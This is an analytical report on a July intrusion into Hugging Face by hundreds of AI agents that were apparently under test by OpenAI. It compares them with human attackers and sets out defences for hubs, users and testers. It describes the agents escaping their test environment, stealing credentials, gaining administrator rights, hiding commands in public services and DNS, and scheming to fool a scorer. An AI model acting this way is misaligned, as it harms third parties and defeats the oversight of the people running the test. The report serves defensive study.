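Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' transcripts and messages, so the evidence that the agents worked in parallel is very good. On the afternoon of 11 July, the agents had a technique for leaking a worker's memory ready at 15:04 and a separate one for running commands ready at 15:31. Meanwhile, an agent was studying the permissions of Hugging Face's clusters. A small human team would probably have done some of these things one after another.

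Working in parallel created coordination problems, as it does in large organisations. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, took on the job of assigning tasks and complained of "too many duplicate efforts". While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board. Other agents passed its assignments on, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that started with it. The agents also developed short signals for claiming a task, asking others to wait or vetoing a plan.

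The agents sent over 70,000 messages and files to one another in about five days, four for every action in Hugging Face's log. Many were about other schemes for fooling the test, so only part of this communication was overhead from the attack. The volume still suggests that an attacker using hundreds of agents does not get hundreds of times the output of one.

### The price of failure

Hatagale counted only 56 recovered actions, or 0.3%, that moved stolen data out, and found that most of the rest achieved nothing. According to Dubach, Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still read one secret object that held 136 keys.

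People can also fail many times with little effort if a script does the work, and password-guessing programs have made millions of failed attempts this way for decades. In July, the AI agents could also fail with little effort at steps that needed some thought, such as working out why the loader had rejected a file and what else it might accept.

But how much a failed attempt sets back the attacker depends partly on the defender. Each refused operation left a record, and the agents could carry on only because the alert didn't reach the on-call engineers. If the worker had been cut off after its first dozen refused operations, the next 72 would have been harder to attempt. Hatagale's remark that such an attacker can be wrong 17,000 times and right once also overstates the agents' advantage. They had to succeed at many successive steps, and one correctly configured account would have stopped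 them or at least forced them to take more steps.

### Shared discoveries

The first credentials the agents got from a worker were on the message board within 26 minutes. Agents working on separate tests then reproduced the file-reading technique without having to repeat the search that had led to it.

Human crews share passwords and tools in chat rooms, and criminals sell them to strangers. The agents shared such material on a larger scale and with less explanation, since a new agent could read a long technical note and use it immediately. The notes also outlasted the agents that wrote them, and the agents that retook OpenAI's package server on 19 July used material left by earlier ones.

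Mistakes spread the same way. PHASEONE arrived about ten hours after the main board started, and the board's founder passed on its own mistaken belief about the scorer. PHASEONE then organised hundreds of agents to work on the problem. A human team can also work from a false assumption for days, but it is more likely to include someone who can phone the people running the test.

### Fatigue and pauses

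Lee, writing for SANS, says that an attacker of this kind never deliberates, pauses between phases or tires of failed attempts. He is right about tiredness. The log shows no break like a night's sleep, and the agents went back to abandoned leads without any sign of discouragement.

AI agents also pause during an intrusion. The transcripts are full of deliberation, and some agents waited for others. According to OpenAI, by 03:06 on 13 July agents had prepared a new attack on its package server but were holding it back until they got a signal from the group. They used it at 08:46, more than five and a half hours later. Morin, the Sysdig researcher, treats breaks in a timeline as a sign of human decisions, but that would have been the wrong conclusion here.

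Each agent also has a limited budget and stops when it runs out. The group kept going only as long as OpenAI's tests supplied new agents. To sustain such a campaign for a month, an attacker would have to pay for a month of computing.

### Noisy evidence

Scanners produce far more log entries than the agents did, but their entries look alike, so a filter can remove them together. Human crews tend to reuse their tools, which helps investigators connect one machine with the next, but the agents wrote new tools in each short-lived environment. Swarm traces found hundreds of different ways of encoding the attack code, some with several layers.

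The agents also kept changing names and addresses. Intelliway and Hatagale both report that agents enrolled machines in Hugging Face's VPN 181 times, and Intelliway adds that they used a random name and a new address each time. noze interprets 181 as the number of devices the agents could reach, so the count of enrolments is uncertain. If it is correct, blocking the intruders one machine at a time would have achieved little.

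Heavy activity also helps defenders because it makes an intrusion easier to detect. A careful human spy might have used the first stolen credential, copied one dataset and left a few dozen entries in the logs. Hugging Face's tools detected the agents, although the alert was handled poorly.

### The case that little was new

The SANS Internet Storm Center argued in July that the techniques were ordinary and only the operator was new. In its view, AI makes attacks faster, larger and cheaper but does not fundamentally change how they work, and the remedies stay the same.

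A lot of evidence supports this. Elastic recognised the attack path, and Intelliway, which sells AI-based defence and might be expected to stress novelty, says that every technique appears in ordinary penetration-test reports. OpenAI accepts that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". The strongest evidence is that in 2024 Wiz's researchers did by hand, at Hugging Face, much of what the agents did there two years later, through the same kind of mistake.

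The storm centre also warned against reading too much into a test with safeguards deliberately reduced. The early accounts came from the companies involved, and a story about a model too capable to contain can serve as advertising. The centre noted that the best models solved only about 10 to 20% of the tasks in benchmarks such as ExploitGym.

Some of these doubts have since weakened. Wijk and colleagues independently read the agents' transcripts, and Swarm traces found much of the attack code in public places online. The benchmark figure is a poor guide to what the July models could do, as OpenAI found that its models had solved 700 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks at least once. Solving a task at least once is a looser standard than solving it in a single attempt, but an intruder with hundreds of agents also gets many attempts.

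The word "mundane" describes the types of flaw better than the work of finding them. Nobody had reported these flaws in Artifactory or in Hugging Face's loader, and discovering several of them in a few days takes skill. Hatagale considers the command channel among the most novel parts of the attack, because the agents designed a message format that worked over any public service they could reach. But spies and criminals have long hidden messages on public sites, so here again the agents were using an old method skilfully.

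The storm centre's view that the operator's speed and autonomy are new largely holds up against these objections, but the case for speed is weaker because criminals with a good credential reach the same point in minutes. The evidence is much stronger for the agents' autonomy and for the amount of varied work they did without human staff. As Dubach cautions, though, one unusual test with reduced safeguards can't show how often agents will behave like this.

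| Feature | Did it differ from an intrusion run by people? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Types of flaw and order of stages | No | Strong; vendors, OpenAI and the 2024 research agree |
| Direction of each step | Yes; no person chose the target or the steps | Strong; transcripts and OpenAI's records |
| Time from entry to administrator rights | No; fast criminals are quicker | Strong overall, though the exact time is uncertain |
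| Time to find new flaws | Probably faster | Weak; no matching human figures |
| Actions per hour | More than one person could manage, but within reach of a team and far below a scanner | Moderate; the log is partial |
| Decisions per hour | Probably more than a small crew could make, and with no skilled staff | Weak; no direct count exists |
| Paths tried in parallel | Yes, in number; about 700 agents took part | Strong |
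| Cheap failure | Yes, at steps that need judgement | Moderate; it also depended on the missed alert |
| Shared discoveries | Wider and quicker sharing, including of mistakes | Strong that it happened; weak on how crews compare |
| Fatigue | No sign of it, though agents waited for one another and their runs ended | Moderate |
| Noisy evidence | More varied than a scanner's or a typical crew's | Strong on the variety; weak on how crews compare |

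## What model hubs and their users can do

Some defences are much less effective against an attacker who can try thousands of times. Suppose each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is about 2% for a person who tries 20 times and over 99% for a group of agents that tries 5,000 times. The best measures against agents make a step impossible, for example by keeping passwords off the machine, or stop the attacker from trying again.

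Most claims that a measure would have stopped the July intrusion come from people who already know the agents' route, and some of them sell the product they recommend. If a measure had blocked that route, the agents might have found another, as they did several times. Still, the record is detailed enough to show which step each measure would have affected.

### Finding leaked tokens

The agents first got write access to Hugging Face through 14 user tokens in a public dataset. A hub issues its users' tokens, so it knows their format and can search every public upload for them. It can then check whether each match still works and, if so, cancel the token and tell the owner. The search has to cover old versions of files and the contents of data tables as well as scripts.

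Cancelling the 14 tokens would have cut the agents off from those accounts, but probably would only have delayed them. Agents in an earlier experiment had found six other tokens in May, and anyone can open a free account. *Swarm traces* reports that agents tried to build programs to solve the puzzles that block automated sign-ups.

Narrower tokens would not have helped much at this step either, since permission to write to a single dataset is enough to upload a harmful one, but they protect the rest of the owner's account. After the 2024 leak of Spaces secrets, Hugging Face said it would retire its older, broader tokens "in the near future", according to Lifeboat Foundation's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*. The company also began keeping Spaces secrets in a key management service.

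Cancelling a token mainly harms its owner, whose programs stop working. A warning period would be easier on owners, but in July the agents shared the tokens as soon as they found them.

Cancelling credentials also limits the damage after a break-in. Swarm traces found that some of the Hugging Face keys the agents stole stayed on public links for more than two months. By then the keys were useless because Hugging Face had revoked them in July.

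### Opening uploads without secrets or a network

Hugging Face has closed the two flaws that let datasets read a worker's files and run code on it. Other flaws probably remain in the many libraries that workers use, so a hub also needs to limit what a compromised worker can do.

A hub can split the job of processing an uploaded file between two programs. A trusted program holds the credentials and fetches the file. It passes the file to a second program, which opens it in a new virtual machine with no credentials and no network connection. The trusted program then collects the result and deletes the virtual machine.

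With this design, the first harmful dataset would have returned settings with nothing worth stealing. The template flaw would still have run the agents' code, but that code could not have downloaded instructions every five seconds or requested credentials from Amazon's cloud. This design would have blocked more of the later steps than any other measure proposed since July.

It would not have removed every danger. The uploader can still see the result on the preview page, and a hostile result could attack the trusted program that collects it. The virtual machine may also have flaws. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, notes that developers of modern browsers assume the sandbox will eventually fail and put further barriers behind it. He was criticising OpenAI's test environment, but the same reasoning applies to a dataset worker.

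Starting a virtual machine for every job takes time and memory, which adds up on a hub with a million datasets. Some datasets consist of references to files elsewhere on the internet, so the trusted program would have to fetch those files first, or the hub would have to do without a preview. A hub could save money by using virtual machines only for unusual formats and opening simple tables without one, as long as its own software determines each file's format, because an attacker can label a file as anything.

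Filtering what a dataset may request takes less work but gives weaker protection. According to Elastic, Hugging Face's list of permitted remote addresses stopped the agents' early attempts to reach cloud credentials through the loader, but it did not stop them from switching to local files.

### Blocking the cloud's identity service

A dataset worker does not need the temporary credentials that Amazon's cloud gives each server, so a network rule can block it from reaching the service that issues them. Hugging Face blocked this access for all programs in the cluster after the intrusion, according to noze.

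In July, the block would have prevented the agents from using credentials taken from that service to pose as one of the cluster's machines. They could still have gained administrator rights over several clusters, because they got those through a different credential, the worker's own Kubernetes account.

Setting up the block takes almost no effort, but it may break programs that no one realized were using the server's credentials. Engineers first have to find those programs and give each its own identity. This may be one reason companies leave the service open long after they learn of the danger.

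### Fewer and narrower credentials

The agents' attack provides some direct evidence that narrow permissions help. Kubernetes's limits on a single machine's credentials stopped one GPT-5.6 Sol agent, though another agent got around them.

The most useful restriction would have been a permission rule that stopped the worker's account from reading the shared connector's secret. The agents would then have needed another route to the connector. Such rules need no new products, but they take staff time because somebody has to work out which secrets each program uses. A rule that is too strict can also break a working service.

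Tailscale, which makes the VPN software that Hugging Face used, asks why a single store held 136 long-lived keys. It suggests two alternatives. A company can put its long-lived keys in a vault that hands out only temporary ones, or it can send requests through a proxy that adds the key on the way, so that the program making the request never has it.

Tailscale says its own proxy, fully deployed, would have prevented the agents from reading the 136 keys. That is a vendor's judgement about its own product, but the mechanism is sound, because an intruder cannot copy a key that the program never receives. The intruder can still send requests through the proxy while controlling the program. Tailscale admits that most of its customers have not looked at this product, and that the other kind of vault takes a lot of work to set up and maintain.

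Short-lived credentials help more after defenders have shut an intruder out than while the intruder is still inside. When a stolen credential expired, the July agents could have read the new one from the same worker. Once an intruder is shut out, stolen credentials soon stop working, even if nobody knows which ones were taken. Hugging Face had to replace all its credentials, and a company whose credentials last an hour would have far fewer to replace.

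The key for adding machines to the VPN was long-lived and reusable. Tailscale reports that the agents enrolled 181 machines with it, which supports Intelliway and Hatagale's reading of that number. A single-use key would have admitted only one machine. A company can also have its build systems prove their identity each time they join the VPN, so that there is no stored key for an intruder to find. This does not keep out an intruder who already controls a build system.

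Tailscale can also tie a machine's identity to a security chip so that nobody can copy it to another computer. The company turned this off by default on Linux and Windows because it caused problems on some users' hardware.

### Reviewing administrator rights

The shared connector gave the agents control of several clusters because somebody had mistakenly put its account in a group with unlimited rights. noze advises companies to list every account in that group and ask why it is there. This is the most cost-effective measure against the July route, because the list takes minutes to produce and correcting the mistake would have confined the agents to a much smaller part of the company.

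The review would have left the agents with the machines and secrets they already had. It has to be repeated regularly, because one careless change can restore the same rights the next day. Removing an account from the group may break a tool that depends on rights it was never meant to have, so engineers need to test the change first.

Hugging Face says it has also introduced stricter admission controls. In Kubernetes, these are checks on requests to start or change programs. They can block a program that asks for access to a machine's whole disk. A program asked for this access on the evening of 11 July, when an agent took over a machine. The checks would not have helped when an agent took over a privileged program that was already running. An intruder with administrator rights can switch them off, so they are most useful early in an attack. System software sometimes needs access to the whole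 disk, and attackers can look for any exceptions made for it.

### Protecting signing keys

Hugging Face's internal services used a private key to sign tokens and a public key to check them. A service that only checks tokens needs only the public key, so a company can keep the private key in very few places. The agents found Hugging Face's private key among a cluster's ordinary secrets.

A company can keep the private key in a dedicated service or hardware device that signs tokens on request and never reveals the key. With this setup, the agents could not have made tokens in the Modal container, outside Hugging Face's network. They could still have obtained tokens if they controlled a program with permission to request signatures, but each request would have left a record, and their access would have ended when Hugging Face shut that program down.

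The signing service has to be very reliable, because internal logins fail when it goes down. It also adds a short delay to each new token. These drawbacks are acceptable for a hub that stores thousands of companies' private files.

### Linking signals and waking someone up

Detection changes the arithmetic of repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding and a chance *q* of setting off an alarm that gets the intruder thrown out. If neither happens, the intruder tries again. The chance that they succeed before an alarm stops them is

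*p* / (*p* + *q*)

If *p* is 0.1% and *q* is 1%, the result is about 9%, no matter how many attempts the intruder can make. In July, *q* was close to zero for most of the weekend because the alarms did not reach anyone who could act. The formula also assumes that responders can shut out all the agents at once, because removing one out of hundreds would achieve very little.

A useful alarm usually has to combine several weak signals. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face describing how it had to connect thousands of minor events while the agents were still active. The agents' many failures hid the few steps that worked.

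Elastic recommends watching for steps an intruder needs to take whatever method they use. Its four main examples are a worker starting a command shell or downloader, a program collecting credentials, unusual use of those credentials, and a connection to an unusual destination. This approach would have suited the template attack well. The earlier file-reading attack might have escaped the first rule because the worker did not have to start another program. Watching for use of the stolen credentials would have offered a better chance of catching it.

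Elastic sells the software that applies these rules. It recreated the intrusion from public reports and invented data and ran it through one of its products, though it does not claim complete coverage. The exercise shows that the product can connect such events as parts of one attack, but not that it would have picked them out of Hugging Face's normal traffic.

Elastic lists several signs that an intruder may be an AI agent: commands repeated after they have already worked, skilled steps followed by malformed ones, and searches that name benchmarks. It advises using these signs only as supporting evidence. A criminal's agent would have no reason to mention a benchmark.

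Hugging Face says a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. On 11 July, the agents ran their first command on a worker at 16:07 and first used a worker's cloud credentials from outside at 17:33. If responders had shut down all dataset workers within an hour of that first command, the agents would not yet have controlled a whole machine. But the agents would still have had the production credentials they stole that morning, so responders would have had to replace those too.

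Paging people more readily means more false alarms, including at night. OpenAI has adopted a rule for its own research that may reduce the harm from hesitation. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. A hub could apply the same rule to its dataset workers with little disruption, because pausing them mostly delays new previews, and people can still download files.

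### Watching traffic to reputable services

Dataset workers have little reason to contact paste sites or the other reputable services that the agents used, so a list of permitted destinations would have blocked those connections.

The hub's own datasets are harder to block because the worker has to read them. A trusted program could give each worker only the dataset for its current job, which would have cut off the command channel that the agents built from public datasets. The program would also have to stop the worker from writing to any public repository. Neither rule is practical for the whole company, since programmers use paste sites and link shorteners for ordinary work. Elsewhere, the company can only look for unusual patterns, such as a server contacting a site for the first time or requesting the same file every few seconds.

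An isolated worker needs its DNS lookups blocked as well as its web traffic. DNS is the system that looks up website names, and a program can hide data in the names it asks about. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes how the security company Check Point used such lookups to send commands into ChatGPT's code sandbox and get results out, although the sandbox blocked ordinary web connections. OpenAI fixed this in February 2026. Swarm traces reports that the July agents also used DNS requests to carry data out.

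### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks like a real password or token but gives access to nothing. No legitimate program uses it, so any attempt to log in with it is a strong sign of an intruder. Security teams can also set up decoy accounts, package repositories and clusters.

Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, argues in his SANS commentary that companies should use decoys liberally against agents. A decoy gives a clear signal, unlike the July agents' early probes. He also says agents cannot easily tell a real credential from a false one, and that decoys waste their time. He offers no test results for this, and tells readers to discount his enthusiasm because he helped write the paper.

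There is good evidence that agents try the credentials they find. Raftari recounts that in a May 2026 test, Google's Gemini used credentials from public code repositories to enter two real organisations. Claude tried stolen credentials on other systems during the 2025 espionage campaign, and the July agents tested user tokens, cloud keys and messaging tokens, some of them almost immediately. An agent that tries every key it finds will probably try a decoy too, though none of these cases measured how well decoys work.

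The best place for a decoy on a hub is in the dataset worker's settings. One of the agents posted those settings on the message board at 05:04 on 11 July, 11 hours before the first command ran on a worker. If they had included a decoy and an agent had tried it that morning, Hugging Face would have had a clear warning well before that command. A decoy in a public dataset would be less informative, because ordinary thieves and curious users would set it off too.

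Decoys may work less well on later agents. The agents in July were already wary of a scorer that might catch them cheating, and a model can read published advice about decoys. One agent that recognises a decoy can also warn hundreds of others, but the defender needs only one agent to use the decoy before the warning spreads. Decoys take little work to create, though staff have to keep them believable and prevent their own security scans from triggering them. An alert from a decoy is also useless if, like the alert in July, it doesn't reach anyone.

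OpenAI is adding tripwires based on deception to its research systems. Its report does not give results for them.

### A model for investigations

Hugging Face advises companies to have a self-hosted model ready. Such a model would have saved time for the investigators of the July intrusion, and they could have known sooner which stolen credentials to replace, but it would not have stopped any step of the intrusion.

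Companies that plan to use a commercial AI model in incident response should test it on real attack material beforehand. The SANS Internet Storm Center points out that a response plan built around such a model may fail on that material. A model can pass a trial on harmless sample logs and still refuse to process logs from a real attack.

Hardware is the main cost. In the comments under Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a smaller model would suffice for companies without powerful servers. Another answered that GLM-5.2 could do such an analysis on four "sparks", probably Nvidia's small desktop AI computers. Neither gave any measurements. A small company willing to show its logs to an incident-response firm could instead arrange access to a suitable model through that firm.

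### Testing one's own defences continuously

A defence that worked last year may no longer work. The dataset workers, for example, had a weakness that Wiz had reported in another Hugging Face service two years earlier. A daily automated test could try to reach the server's cloud credentials from inside a worker and raise an alarm if it succeeds. Similar tests could try to read another program's secrets or connect to a forbidden address.

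These simple tests check only for known mistakes. OpenAI recommends that companies also use AI agents to attack their own systems continuously, since agents may find combinations of small weaknesses that no checklist includes. This is plausible, because test agents found several such combinations in July without being asked. But continuous testing means running capable hacking agents near production systems, so these agents need the same containment as any other agent under test. The company also needs enough engineers to fix the weaknesses the agents find.

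Mitiga's *Hugging Face Agentic Attack* describes how the security vendor modelled the July intrusion against its own platform and scored itself. Such an exercise can be useful to the company that runs it, but customers should give the score less weight because the vendor designed both the test and the product.

### What Hugging Face has changed

Hugging Face announced most of its changes in its 16 July disclosure, while it was still investigating. The block on cloud credentials appeared in its later timeline.

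| Measure | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the dataset flaws used to get in | Adopted | Hugging Face |
| Rebuilding compromised machines and replacing credentials | Adopted | Hugging Face |
| Stricter admission controls on clusters | Adopted | Hugging Face |
| Paging a responder within minutes of a serious alert | Adopted | Hugging Face |
| Blocking programs in the cluster from the server's cloud credentials | Adopted | noze |
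| Reviewing security policies with outside specialists | Under way on 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Isolating whatever runs untrusted code | Proposed by others | SANS Internet Storm Center |
| Replacing stored keys with a vault or proxy | Proposed by others | Tailscale |
| Using decoys widely | Proposed by others | SANS |
| Attacking one's own systems continuously with AI agents | Proposed by others | OpenAI |

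Hugging Face may have adopted some of the proposed measures without announcing them, and its descriptions of the ones it did announce are brief. "Stricter admission controls", for example, could mean a ban on all privileged programs or only a few extra checks. Without an independent test, outsiders cannot judge how well the new controls would withstand an attack.

### What users can do

After the intrusion, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Replacing a token takes minutes, plus the time to update every program that uses it. Users should also give each program its own token, with only the permissions it needs. If a token leaks, they can cancel it without stopping their other programs, and the activity record shows which program the token came from.

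The 14 tokens in July came from published data, so users should search a dataset for secrets before uploading it. Records of AI agents' work need particular care because they may include any passwords the agents used or read.

When downloading models, users can choose Safetensors files over pickle and avoid running scripts from repositories they have no reason to trust. They can also pin a model, which means requesting one exact version by its identifier instead of the latest. If someone else later takes over the publisher's account, a user's program still gets the pinned version, or an error if that version no longer exists. Pinning does not help if the chosen version is itself harmful, and users have to check for updates themselves.

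A model that still needs pickle should run in a container or virtual machine with no stored passwords and no internet access. The malware behind the fake Privacy Filter would have had little to steal there. Isolation is inconvenient, especially for a large model that needs direct access to graphics processors, so a company may prefer to have one team check and convert pickle models for everyone else.

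These precautions protect users from harmful uploads but do little to protect their private data if someone breaks into the hub. An owner can encrypt a sensitive dataset before uploading it and keep the key elsewhere, but the hub then cannot preview or search the data, which removes much of the reason for putting it there. It may be simpler to store very sensitive data somewhere else.

Applications that users run can also expose other people, as the open application at Modal did. Users should require a login and limit outgoing connections, though this inconveniences researchers who want an open service.

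### What organisations that test agents can do

OpenAI's tests caused the July intrusion, so its changes are at least as important as the hub's. OpenAI says its high-risk tests must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and may not reach the internet even indirectly through another server. When a task requires web material, the agents can use only stored copies. OpenAI is also trying to prevent a compromised program from changing the network rules that apply to it.

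The second layer matters because the first may have an unknown flaw. Two layers that depend on the same server or password can still fail together, as Hugging Face's VPN and code repositories did. This kind of isolation also slows research, because someone has to supply in advance every package and web page that a task needs.

Raftari recommends checking the boundary before a test starts and again while it runs. A small program inside the environment could regularly try to contact an outside address and stop the test if it gets an answer. In the Claude and Gemini tests, where a connection had been left open by mistake, this should have revealed the problem immediately. In OpenAI's test, the controls would have blocked the attempt and the program would have missed the way out, which was through Artifactory, so the check has to try every server the agents can reach. Raftari presents these recommendations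 as hypotheses for later experiments.

He also argues that a test should not let an agent use a credential just because it works. A separate control would first confirm that the target belongs to the test. This might have stopped Gemini, which guessed one password and found other credentials in public. An agent might still get around the control, so the control cannot replace isolation.

Testers should also check that their tasks can be solved. Anthropic now does this, and tells its agents more explicitly what they may attack. For a benchmark like ExploitGym, this check is difficult because even its designers don't have a solution for every task. If testers drop every task that no model has solved, they also lose the hardest solvable tasks, which are the most useful for measuring new models. They can instead keep those tasks and give some credit for a well-supported report that a task seems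 impossible. But some agents would then give up too early, so the test might underestimate what they can do.

An agent in trouble also needs a way to contact a person, which some of the July agents thought they lacked. A reporting tool inside the test environment would be easy to add, but it would help only if someone reads the reports and can stop the test. Most of the agents never considered reporting, so testers can't rely mainly on agents' reports to detect problems.

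OpenAI also monitors its agents' written reasoning, and says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may be true, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the attack, when it knew what to look for. In June a person saw an alert but let the test continue. The new rule about pausing after 30 minutes addresses that failure more directly than a better monitor would.

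When agents reach someone else's system, the tester has to tell the system's owner quickly. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face within about a day of the 19 July alert, before it was sure of the connection, and this helped both companies. But the founders of Parse did not learn until 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June, according to Swarm traces. The public heard about Gemini's May break-ins only in September. Google reportedly had not disclosed them earlier because it judged that the affected companies had suffered no damage.

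The tester lacks the information to make that judgement alone. It can see what its agent did, but only the owner knows what the stolen password gives access to or whether anyone else has used it since. Early notice will sometimes be unnecessary and may embarrass the tester, but it lets the owner cancel credentials and save logs before the logs expire.
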